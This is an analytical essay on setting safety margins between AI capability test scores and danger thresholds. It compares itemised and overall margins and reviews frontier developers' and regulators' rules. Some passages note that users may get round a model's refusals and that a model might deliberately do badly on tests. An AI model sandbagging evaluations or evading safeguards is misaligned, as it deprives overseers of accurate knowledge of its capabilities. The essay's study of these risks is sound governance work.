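# Itemised or Overall: How to Set Safety Margins for Dangerous AI Capabilities

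## What a capability margin is and the two ways to set one

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release, and often during training. These are skills that could help someone do serious harm, or that would let a model do it unaided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists, among others, cyber skills, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, psychological manipulation, deception, and the ability to do AI research. A developer compares the test result with a level it has decided to treat as dangerous. Because a test can miss part of what a model can do, and capability can grow after the test, a cautious developer acts before the result reaches that level. The gap it requires between the test result and the dangerous level is a safety margin, which some documents call a safety buffer.

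A developer can set a margin in two ways. It can list the reasons why the real capability may exceed the measured one, put a number on each, and combine the numbers. Or it can ask people who know the model and the tests for a single overall estimate of how much room is enough. Few people in AI have directly debated which method is better, though engineers have long experience of both. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), which proposes a margin of safety for AI models, borrows the idea from the engineer's safety factor and gives 4 or more as the usual figure for fasteners on critical structures. A single number like this, the multiple by which strength must exceed expected load, is a global safety factor. Some branches of engineering have replaced it with partial safety factors, which are separate multipliers for each load and for strength.

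### From a test to a decision

A developer starts with a harm it fears and judges how capable a model would have to be to cause it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes this capability threshold as the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. Its example is a model that can write malicious code and spread through a network from the inside with a high chance of evading standard security software. A developer's rules require stronger safeguards, or a halt, once a model reaches the threshold.

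Testers then assemble tasks that draw on the same skill, run the model on them and combine the results into a score. If the score is far enough below the threshold, the developer clears the model, meaning that the developer continues training or releases it under the existing safeguards. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, signatories similarly set criteria for acceptable risk and then decide whether to proceed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

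One convenient way to score a model is by how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks it can complete. "Twice as capable" has a plain meaning on this scale, but not on a percentage scale, where a model that solves 60% of the tasks cannot double its score.

A score just below the threshold is weak evidence that the model itself is below it, because the two numbers describe different things. The score shows how one version of the model performed on one set of tasks, with the tools and time the testers allowed. The threshold concerns what the model could do, up to the next assessment, for anyone who gets hold of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes further and concludes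 that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do, because test tasks may be tidier than real ones or the answers may have been in the model's training data. A margin protects only against errors that make a model look safer than it is, and one that is too wide holds back models that would have done no harm.

### What the margin has to cover

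Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance using prompts, tools, extra training or more computation. If testers do too little, they leave an elicitation shortfall, the gap between what they got the model to do and what it could have done at the time. For instance, testers who stop a model after a fixed amount of work will record a failure on a problem it would have solved with ten times as much work.

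McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six recent models much larger budgets of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) than published tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9. But scores on the medical test HealthBench rose only 0.3 points with more than six hundred times the usual budget. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test, also rose 0.3 points, although its usual budget was already large and the experiment did not quite double it. A shortfall measured on one test is therefore a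 poor guide to the shortfall on another. On 71 hacking challenges, which come closer to a dangerous capability, all ten models with results were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens, so the full shortfall is unknown. There is also no obvious point at which to stop looking for improvements, because some way of improving a model's performance will always remain, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes. That paper leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

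Post-release enhancement is capability that someone adds to a finished model through better prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation per answer. For example, a model might complete tasks it failed in testing once a user connects it to a program that lets it run and correct its own code. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on a common scale. They estimated how much training computation the same kind of model would have needed to perform as well without the enhancement, and divided that by the computation actually used. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a ratio above 5, and some above 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run.

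Those figures need care because they concern models from 2023 and earlier and rest on other researchers' published results. Davidson and colleagues don't place great confidence in any single figure. The figures are also multiples of training computation, so a gain of 5 does not mean that a model can handle tasks five times as long. A technique that testers could have used but did not belongs to the elicitation shortfall. If a developer also uses the same evidence to set an allowance for later enhancement, it counts that technique twice.

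Growth between assessments is the capability a model gains from further training before its next assessment. A model that tested below the threshold in March may cross it by June, before the next test in July. Developers can track this growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of training computation and improvements in methods into a single measure.

Scores also carry ordinary measurement error. McFadyen and colleagues used a sample of 12 FrontierMath problems, so one lucky or unlucky answer changes the score on a single run by about eight percentage points. Such luck raises scores as often as it lowers them, but a developer still allows for it because an unluckily low score could lead them to clear a dangerous model.

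Safeguard failure differs from the rest of the list because it changes who can use the model's capabilities without changing the capabilities themselves. For example, a model might score low on a cyberattack test because it refuses to help, and a user might then find wording that gets past the refusals. To avoid this, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends testing models without safeguards that suppress their capabilities. Refusals then no longer lower the score, but the developer may still rely on monitoring or security against theft when it decides what level of capability is tolerable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether current safeguards will hold for more capable systems.

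The developer's list may leave out some sources. For example, many copies of a model working together might manage what a single copy cannot, and a developer that had considered only single copies would have no entry for this. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* points out that some capabilities of a general-purpose model may be unknown even when the developer deploys it. A developer can add a residual allowance for unlisted sources, though it will have little data for deciding how large to make it.

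### The two decision rules

An allowance is the part of a margin that covers one named source of error or change. It usually takes the form of a multiplier: an allowance of 1.5 for elicitation expresses the belief that the model could really have managed tasks half as long again as those it completed. An itemised margin consists of such allowances, each with a stated size and a stated basis, and the rule that goes with it is:

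*Clear the model only if score × allowance 1 × allowance 2 × … is less than the threshold.*

Multiplying factors is the same as adding them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The rule can therefore also take this form:

*log(score) + log(allowance 1) + log(allowance 2) + … < log(threshold)*

People who talk of adding up allowances and people who talk of multiplying them may thus have the same calculation in mind.

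The calculation assumes that each source raises capability by the same proportion whatever the others do, which may not hold. Davidson and colleagues suspect that several enhancements applied to one task yield much less than the product of their separate gains. If so, the rule is too strict. But they also report that larger models often benefit more from enhancements than smaller ones do, so growth and enhancement could reinforce each other, which would make the rule too lax.

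An overall margin is one that people set as a whole, by judgment, without dividing it into sized parts. If they express it as a number, the rule is:

*Clear the model only if score × one judged factor is less than the threshold.*

To set an overall margin, a panel reads the results and decides whether the gap is wide enough. The panel may well consider elicitation, enhancement and other factors, but the margin is still an overall one because nobody has specified how much of it is for each factor.

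A developer can apply either kind of margin to the threshold instead of the score, by dividing the threshold and treating the lower figure as an alarm level. Davidson and colleagues mention a less visible method, which is to make the test easier to "pass" by lowering the success rate that counts as completing a task or the number of tasks that counts as having the capability. Those numbers do not directly show how much extra capability the margin covers. Developers can also accept a smaller margin and monitor more closely. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* notes that where a large factor is impractical, industries may compensate with more frequent inspections and tighter process controls.

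### Naming a source and sizing it

Naming the sources that a margin covers is separate from stating sizes, though the two are easy to confuse. A developer can do both, neither, or only one of them.

| | States a size | States no size |
|---|---|---|
| **Names the sources** | Itemised margin: "1.5 for elicitation, 2 for later enhancement, and so on" | Overall margin with reasons: "we considered elicitation and later enhancement, and the gap is sufficient" |
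| **Does not name them** | Overall margin with a number: "we require a factor of 10" | Overall margin without a number: "the model is comfortably below the threshold" |

An overall margin can thus be as numerical as an itemised one. In an intermediate case, a developer names its sources but gives one figure for all of them together. This is still an overall margin, because the developer doesn't give a figure for each source.

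The top right-hand cell is the easiest to misread, because a list of sources looks like an itemised margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety rules, quotes one company's rules, under which an assessment could take into account "capability improvements after the risk assessment" and the likelihood that someone gets round the safeguards. The quoted passage gives no size for either source. The graders gave the company 25% for how it factors later enhancements into its assessments, and asked for more detail, such as the forecasts it had made to ensure a wide enough buffer.

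### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer fears that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, and sets the capability threshold at tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. In the test, the model scores 4 hours.

The developer uses an itemised margin that multiplies the 4 hours by 1.5 for elicitation, 2 for post-release enhancement, 2 for growth between assessments and 1.3 for measurement error. The combined factor is 7.8, which raises the 4 hours to 31.2. This is below the 40-hour threshold, so the developer clears the model. In base-10 logarithms, the calculation is 0.60 + 0.18 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.11 = 1.49, against 1.60 for the threshold.

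A panel reviewing the same test requires an overall factor of 10. Four hours times 10 is 40 hours, which is not below the threshold, so the panel does not clear the model. Expressed as alarm levels, the developer's margin allows any score below about 5.1 hours, and the panel's allows any score below 4 hours.

The panel and the developer agree on the score and the threshold, and the panel's margin of 10 is only 28% larger than the developer's 7.8. The developer's list has no allowance for failing safeguards and no residual allowance. Adding a fifth allowance of 1.3 would bring its result to 40.6 hours and reverse its decision. But the panel has not said that its larger margin is meant to cover either omission, and it may think instead that one of the four allowances is too small.

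Whether a developer should prefer the list or the panel depends on four disputed questions. The first is whether splitting a margin into parts makes the total more accurate or only spreads the guesswork over more numbers. The second is whether naming each allowance lets people who want a model released bargain the margin down item by item, or makes such bargaining easier to see. The third is whether a list draws attention away from what it omits, or drawing it up helps people find what they would otherwise miss. The fourth is whether seeing the parts helps outsiders check and compare margins, or leads them to take a precise-looking list for better evidence than it is.

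## What developers and regulators have written into their rules

Written rules on margins range from a sixfold buffer, which one company adopted and dropped after a year, to a European code that lists what a margin must cover but leaves the sizes open. None of the rules below sets out a full itemised margin, with a size and a basis for every allowance. Companies often rewrite their rules, so the date of each version matters.

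### A buffer of six

Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, set a numerical safety margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments on catastrophic risk. The policy sorted models into safety levels, with stricter security and limits on use at each higher level. The company promised to pause training if a model approached the next level before the matching safeguards were ready. It designed its tests to trigger early enough to allow time for this, aiming for a gap of 6x in effective compute between the trigger point and the capability that concerned it.

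The policy also required testers to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. They had to repeat them every three months as well, because fine-tuning and tools can improve a model's capabilities in ways that are not reflected in the amount of training computation.

The two numbers have to be read together. Suppose a model only just fails to trigger the alarm. It then stands at one sixth of the dangerous level. Training continues, and by the next test the model has four times the effective compute, which puts it at four sixths of the dangerous level. The distance left is

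*6 / 4 = 1.5.*

In the worst case, growth between assessments uses up about 77% of the buffer, measured on a logarithmic scale. A model that scored far below the trigger at the earlier test would have more room, but a margin has to hold in the worst case.

Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue while testers ran their evaluations. The company also relied on the buffer in case testers failed to elicit a model's full capabilities. If a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the buffer, it expected that it would seldom have to withdraw the model altogether. The remaining 1.5x therefore had to cover the running time of the tests, any shortfall in elicitation, ordinary measurement error and unforeseen problems,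 and the policy did not say how much was meant for each.

Anthropic dealt with part of post-release enhancement separately, in its definition of the threshold. A model counted as having reached the next level if it already had the dangerous capability, or would have it after additional post-training work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. This definition names a source of enhancement and gives it a size, but the size is an amount of money rather than a gain in capability. Going by the ratios Davidson and colleagues estimated, a single cheap technique testers had left out could have been worth several times the remaining 1.5x.

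The definition covered only the best techniques that Anthropic knew of at the time. For techniques invented later, the policy relied on the three-monthly tests and the rest of the buffer. The company acknowledged that the size of future post-training improvements was hard to estimate. It suggested that higher safety levels might need a test at every doubling of effective compute, or a more conservative buffer to allow for the pace of these improvements.

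To test for autonomous capabilities, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to build a simple worm that spreads to badly protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because the company expected that a 10% success rate would be easy to improve. A model reached the warning threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, which meant three of the five. Anthropic wrote that it chose the 50% mark to implement its 6x safety buffer, but the policy contains no calculation that connects the two figures. The one-in-ten rule is in effect a separate allowance for elicitation, and the policy doesn't give its size in effective compute either.

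Under the policy, a test's actual buffer could be larger or smaller than the 6x target. If a test triggered, but further analysis showed that the buffer was larger than 6x and the model was not close to dangerous, staff would build new tests. Anthropic would then have to update the policy, with its board's approval, before training could continue.

The 2023 policy gives sizes for some parts of its safety margin but not all. It sets an overall margin of 6x and a separate size for growth between assessments. Readers can work out from these how much is left for everything else, but the policy doesn't divide that remainder any further.

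### The number goes

Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer and the 1% figure in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. It explained in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, that specific methods can go out of date as research moves on, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer to require. Anthropic still called such predictions an aspirational goal.

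In a self-review from the same month, published on the web page that records changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the 6x buffer. To know that a test triggers at one sixth of the dangerous level, a developer must be able to predict how scores will change over the next sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's techniques could not do this with confidence, so staff had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. The figure in the policy therefore did not describe the margin that the tests provided in at least one domain. Anthropic thought the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

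The review also reported that Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that its teams had used the delay to improve elicitation. Some evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though the company believed the risk of a substantial shortfall was low. The new policy lengthened the interval between tests to six months because the company had found that a three-month interval led teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

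This traded one part of the margin against another, allowing more time for capability to grow in exchange for a smaller elicitation shortfall. Anthropic did not quantify either part, but in a footnote to version 2.2, when defining a threshold for the speed of AI progress, it informally estimated that post-training enhancements are worth a factor of 3 a year. At that rate, they are worth about 1.3x over three months and 1.7x over six. Only the three-month figure would have fitted within the 1.5x that remained under the 2023 policy, though Anthropic never combined the 6x buffer with the six-month interval. This suggests that the extra three months are not negligible, but I would not put much weight on an informal estimate made for another purpose.

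Anthropic replaced the buffer with a duty to make a case. It had to run a full assessment when a model had at least 4x the effective compute of the last model fully assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. It used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no measure of how much those methods added. The meaning of 4x also changed slightly. In 2023, Anthropic proposed to track effective compute by a general measure, such as how well a model predicts text. By 2025, it planned to use data closer to the dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science.

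In the assessment, Anthropic's staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". They had to map the likely threats and test for the relevant skills on versions of the model without the safety training that could hide those skills. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add through fine-tuning, tools and expert prompting. They had to forecast informally how much elicitation techniques would improve and how the model would score in the next round of testing. Anthropic included headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it through the company's own fine-tuning products, but noted that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

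This list includes every main source of error sized in the previous section's invented example, except measurement error, but without sizes for any of them. Version 2.2 therefore set an overall margin and gave reasons for it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model was far enough below the threshold. If staff could not make the case that it was, the company had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. If a model was barely below it, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x.

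For the two thresholds on automating AI research, Anthropic instead used an earlier checkpoint. The company considered it enough to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The margin is the gap between those tasks and the work of an entry-level researcher, which the policy does not measure.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. But it wrote that confidently ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

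Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more accountable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no buffer and no 4x or six-month trigger for testing. It lists capability thresholds and, for each, the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make. Anthropic explained that it could not yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It conceded that this is a problem because developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

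The central document is now a Risk Report, which the company has committed to publishing every three to six months. This schedule limits only how long the public waits for an account of the tests, whereas the old rule, which required a test after every fourfold increase, limited how far a model could grow untested.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July 2026, keeps this structure, and the old buffer appears only in its changelog. Anthropic must also publish an analysis outside the regular schedule when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For models in internal use, it must do so within 30 days of determining that one could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The word "significantly" thus replaces the earlier figure of 4x. In the policy's entry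 on automated research, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements. Such thresholds would restore a kind of margin, but the policy doesn't set any.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on its policy, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Staff may well leave room for error when they argue that a model has not crossed a threshold, but they decide how much to leave in each report.

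### Lists of sources without sizes

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, came close to describing an itemised margin in an example protocol of March 2024. The protocol set out what a developer would need to derive an alarm level properly. The developer would first work out what level of capability is dangerous, using the amount of risk it is prepared to tolerate and a threat model, which describes how a model could cause the harm and how capable it would have to be. It would then lower that level to allow for possible further scaling before the next test and for what better elicitation could add. The result would be a mapping from test scores to decisions, in which every step could have its own number and evidence.

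METR did not fill in the numbers because it could not yet defend a full mapping of this kind. It instead proposed a single conservative bound, under which a score below one hour on the task-length scale would be treated as low enough.

The bound seems to rest on the assumption that a model which struggles with an hour's work is so far from carrying out a lengthy criminal project alone that any plausible adjustment would still leave a margin. If the gap is that large, the developer doesn't need to know whether to adjust for elicitation by a factor of 1.5 or 3. But once a model scores above an hour, the bound no longer clears it, and the developer needs the mapping that METR could not supply. The one-hour figure also doesn't establish the size of the margin, which depends on a dangerous level that the protocol doesn't set. Anthropic's checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks had the same structure,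 and by early 2026 the company was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold above it.

Regulators have since taken up the companies' approach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on safety margins than any of the company documents, because it explicitly requires signatories to include one.

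Under Measure 4.1 of the code's chapter on safety and security, a signatory's criteria for the main risks take the form of tiers, which it must define in terms of model capabilities and in a measurable way. The signatory then has to apply a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

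- the sources of risk, for example capabilities that improve after the assessment;
- the assessments themselves, for example a failure to elicit what the model can do, or the past accuracy of similar assessments;
- the effectiveness of safeguards, for example users finding a way round them.

The first two areas cover post-release enhancement, growth and elicitation shortfall. The third extends the margin from capability to risk, so a signatory whose model's capabilities fall well short of a tier might still need room for safeguards that fail. The reference to past accuracy is also unusual. Developers could naturally use it to size an allowance from data, by measuring how far off their earlier assessments were, though the code does not tell them to do this.

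Measure 7.2 covers the Model Report, which signatories send to the European Commission's AI Office. The report must give a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Measure 4.1 of the code requires only that the margin be appropriate and take the three areas into account. One law firm reads the code as imposing a duty to quantify the margin. That reading has some support, since a margin is ordinarily a distance, the tiers have to be measurable, and the "details" of a margin would seem to include its size. But where the drafters wanted measurability, as with the tiers, they wrote it in. Elsewhere the code allows signatories to express their risk estimates in qualitative terms, and it would be odd to demand a numerical margin on a qualitative estimate.

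On balance, this reading goes further than the text supports. A signatory must consider the three areas and explain the margin it arrived at. It may give a number, for the whole or for each part, but a sufficiently detailed explanation in words could satisfy both measures. Just stating that it had considered the three areas probably would not, since Measure 7.2 calls for details.

### Alarm levels at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

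Google DeepMind builds in its safety margin by designing tests to give a warning before a model reaches a capability threshold. In its Frontier Safety Framework, the company calls these thresholds "critical capability levels". In the first version, of May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It said it would design "early warning evaluations" that left an adequate safety buffer before a model reached a critical level.

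Google DeepMind gave no size for its buffer, but its testing interval implies a minimum. If a model's effective compute can grow sixfold between tests, a 6x buffer is used up by the next test, and a smaller one would let the model cross the critical level unnoticed. The protection a buffer gives therefore depends on the testing interval. Anthropic's 6x buffer would have left no margin for elicitation or error at Google DeepMind's interval, but it would have left a factor of 3 under OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, which called for tests at every doubling of effective compute.

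Google DeepMind's second version, of February 2025, replaced the numerical interval with a promise to test regularly. Each early warning evaluation has an "alert threshold", which is set to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next round. During testing, the company gives the model tools and other aids to approximate the systems that people are likely to build with it. The company may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer to remain adequate. The third version, of September 2025, kept alert thresholds.

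The framework names growth and, less directly, enhancement, but gives a size for neither. Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the rule is applied. The model passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level. The company concluded that a revised version might reach that level within the next few months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. Outsiders can tell from this that the company used a margin and acted on it, but not whether the margin was a factor of 2 or of 10.

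The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no numerical interval between assessments. The company assesses each new frontier model it plans to release, and reassesses existing models after significant changes, such as allowing customers to fine-tune them. It runs automated tests with "indicator" thresholds, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. Experts then investigate more thoroughly.

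Under OpenAI's framework, testers are to elicit a model's capabilities using versions that rarely refuse, the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. OpenAI still regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, and commits to accounting for this uncertainty in its assessments. The framework doesn't specify how much a lower bound should count. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

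In July 2025, OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological and chemical capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It did so as a precaution, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. This was in effect a safety margin, which OpenAI applied by judgment and not because a set figure required it.

The table sets the documents side by side.

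| Document | Sources named | Sizes stated | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Growth between tests, low-cost post-training, under-elicitation | 6x buffer; tests every 4x and every three months; 1% of training cost | Policy fixes the numbers; the board approves changes |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Further training, attackers' elicitation, later enhancement, theft and fine-tuning | No buffer; full assessment after 4x or six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
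| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | No list for a margin | No buffer or testing interval; reports every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the Trust |
| METR's example protocol, March 2024 | Scaling and elicitation, alongside risk tolerance and threat model | One bound for the whole: a score below one hour | The developer that adopts it |
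| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Changes in risk sources, errors of assessment, failure of safeguards | None | The signatory, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Growth before the next test, tools and other aids | None; the 2024 version had tests every 6x and every three months | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Under-elicitation, later improvements in elicitation | None | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |

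## The case for named and sized allowances

Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer because it could not predict how large it needed to be. Supporters of an itemised margin accept that the numbers are uncertain, but want developers to write them down so that others can test, dispute and correct each one. Nobody in AI seems to have made this case in full. METR came close with its 2024 protocol, which it wanted to depend little on "subjective judgment calls", and other writers have asked for published assumptions, precise thresholds or safeguards sized by formula. The best-developed example of an itemised margin comes from structural engineering, where many codes have replaced a single safety factor with several separate ones since the 1970s.

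### What a stated allowance makes possible

In the earlier invented example, a model that scored 4 hours passed because multiplying its score by the developer's combined factor of 7.8 gave 31.2 hours, below the 40-hour threshold. Suppose new research on similar models shows that tests of this kind detect only half of what a model can do. The developer raises its elicitation allowance from 1.5 to 2, which raises the combined factor to 10.4, and the model fails at 41.6 hours. The other three allowances don't change, because the research doesn't affect them.

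A panel that had required an overall factor of 10 would find the same research harder to use. It never decided how much of the 10 was for elicitation, so its members could reasonably argue either that the factor already covers the finding or that it should rise to 13.

A developer can also use the list to decide which extra work would lower the combined factor most. Running a far larger set of tasks could remove the allowance of 1.3 for measurement error, which would lower the factor from 7.8 to 6. If capability grows steadily, testing twice as often would cut the allowance for growth from 2 to about 1.4, which would lower the factor from 7.8 to 5.5.

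Suppose the next model scores 6 hours and a manager wants to release it. A factor of 7.8 gives 46.8 hours, and the manager needs a factor below 6.7. To get there, somebody has to lower a particular allowance and say what has changed, for example that the next test will come sooner. A panel that sets a single overall factor can lower it from 10 to 6 just because its members feel more confident.

The parts of a margin also serve different purposes, and the need for them ends at different times. One part covers what testers failed to elicit, another gives the developer some months of warning to prepare safeguards, and another allows for better elicitation methods in future. Once the safeguards are ready, the developer no longer needs the warning time. Future methods matter less for a model the developer can withdraw than for one a thief has copied. A developer that has sized each part separately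 can remove or enlarge the right one when circumstances change.

### Published assumptions and computed buffers

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, wanted this kind of precision. When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, SaferAI complained that the company had moved from precise definitions to vague descriptions. Under the first policy, a model reached the next safety level for autonomy if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks. Under the second, the threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, with effective scaling increasing roughly a thousandfold within a year. Anthropic would show that a model was below the threshold when it needed to. SaferAI thought this made it easy to change the standard as capabilities advanced, and it had expected the policy to become more specific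 as the company's risk management matured. SaferAI was not hostile to Anthropic, and its first ratings gave the company the highest score of six, 2.2 out of 5, as TIME reported.

SaferAI's complaint was about thresholds and safeguards, and it somewhat overstated how precise the first policy was. The half-of-the-tasks rule used five placeholder tasks that Anthropic expected to change. But the rule was specific enough for an outsider to notice and object when the company replaced it.

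Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests. The two authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. They argue that when testers infer from a low score that a model is safe, they rely on assumptions they may never have examined. For an existing model there are three:

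- the testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones;
- the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

Forecasts about future models require seven more assumptions. One is that warning signs appear far enough ahead of the dangerous capability for testers to catch them. Another is that testers track everything that raises capability, including computation, better data and better methods. Under the proposal, a developer would publish and justify its list of assumptions, and outside experts would review the justifications. Regulators could halt development if the tests showed unacceptable danger, or if the developer gave no list or an inadequate one.

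Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some of these assumptions for human misuse. Testers have an advantage over most attackers because they can fine-tune a version of the model that has had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. For a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions, because the model might find a route to harm that no human had considered, or deliberately do badly on the test.

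Under this proposal, developers would name and defend their assumptions but not size them. Barnett and Thiergart hold that nobody can predict how much computation separates the warning signs from the danger. If they are right, an allowance of 2 for growth has no sound basis. Some assumptions can't be translated into a multiplier at all. If a model can do the dangerous task without being able to do the test tasks, multiplying its test score by any factor won't correct the error.

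A supporter of itemised margins can answer that every allowance must have a stated basis as well as a size. A developer with no evidence about growth would have to leave that basis blank, and reviewers would see the gap. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, that gap could be enough to stop the work. A panel giving an overall judgment could miss the same gap, or notice it and say nothing.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a buffer that a regulator could compute. The idea comes from banking rules, under which a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital. It applies to AI systems that companies use internally, and its main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage such a system could spread if it went wrong:

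*ECAR = C × A × R*

*C* is the effective compute used in training. *A* rates the system's autonomy from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far, with unrestricted tools, long-running tasks and broad network access. *R* rates its reach, also from 0 to 1, by the share of other systems and users it could affect, compared with the most widely deployed model. A system with a higher ECAR has to operate under stricter controls, such as isolation from networks, limits on its tools and independent audits.

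In Mehta's worked example, a company uses a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations as an internal research agent. The model's autonomy is 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85) and its reach is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25). The central values give an ECAR of about 3.2 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. But the regulator uses the top of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier. This rule is meant to discourage secrecy, since a company that discloses less gets wider ranges and therefore tighter controls.

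Mehta says partial disclosure pushes the model into the strictest tier, and mentions in particular that the company disclosed only part of the model's access to tools, which widens the range for autonomy. Because every factor is listed, instead of a single judged figure, a reader can check this. With autonomy at the top of its range and reach at its central value, the result is 3.8 × 10²⁵, below the line. With reach at the top and autonomy at its central value, it is 5.3 × 10²⁵, above the line. So the company could disclose everything about its tools and still be in the strictest tier. To leave that tier, it would have to narrow the range for reach.

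A second measure in the proposal comes closer to an elicitation allowance than the formula, which doesn't correct a test score for what testers missed. The measure counts the hours experts have spent probing the model, weighted by their independence and access, and a low total enlarges the buffer. In the example, 1,680 hours of testing count as 588, mostly because the company's own staff, whose hours are weighted at 0.3, did 1,200 of them. That total is below the example's floor of 1,000. Mehta presents all the thresholds as illustrative and the access weights as placeholders, so the proposal shows how a computed buffer would work but leaves the right numbers to later trials.

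### Why one factor gives unequal safety

Structural engineers must ensure that a structure's strength exceeds the load on it, although they know neither exactly. In a lecture on managing landslide risk, Lacasse (2022), of the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute, objected to relying on a global safety factor alone. She quoted the soil engineer Peter Lumb, who wrote in 1966 that there seems to be no such thing as "the" factor of safety. A factor of 1.5 can correspond to very different probabilities of failure, depending on how uncertain the strength and the load are. Yet codes require the same factor whether engineers know a slope's soil well or poorly, which Lacasse considers illogical.

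The size of this effect follows from a formula that Galambos (1981), in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, used to compare steel designs:

*reliability index = ln(average strength / average load) / √(strength spread² + load spread²)*

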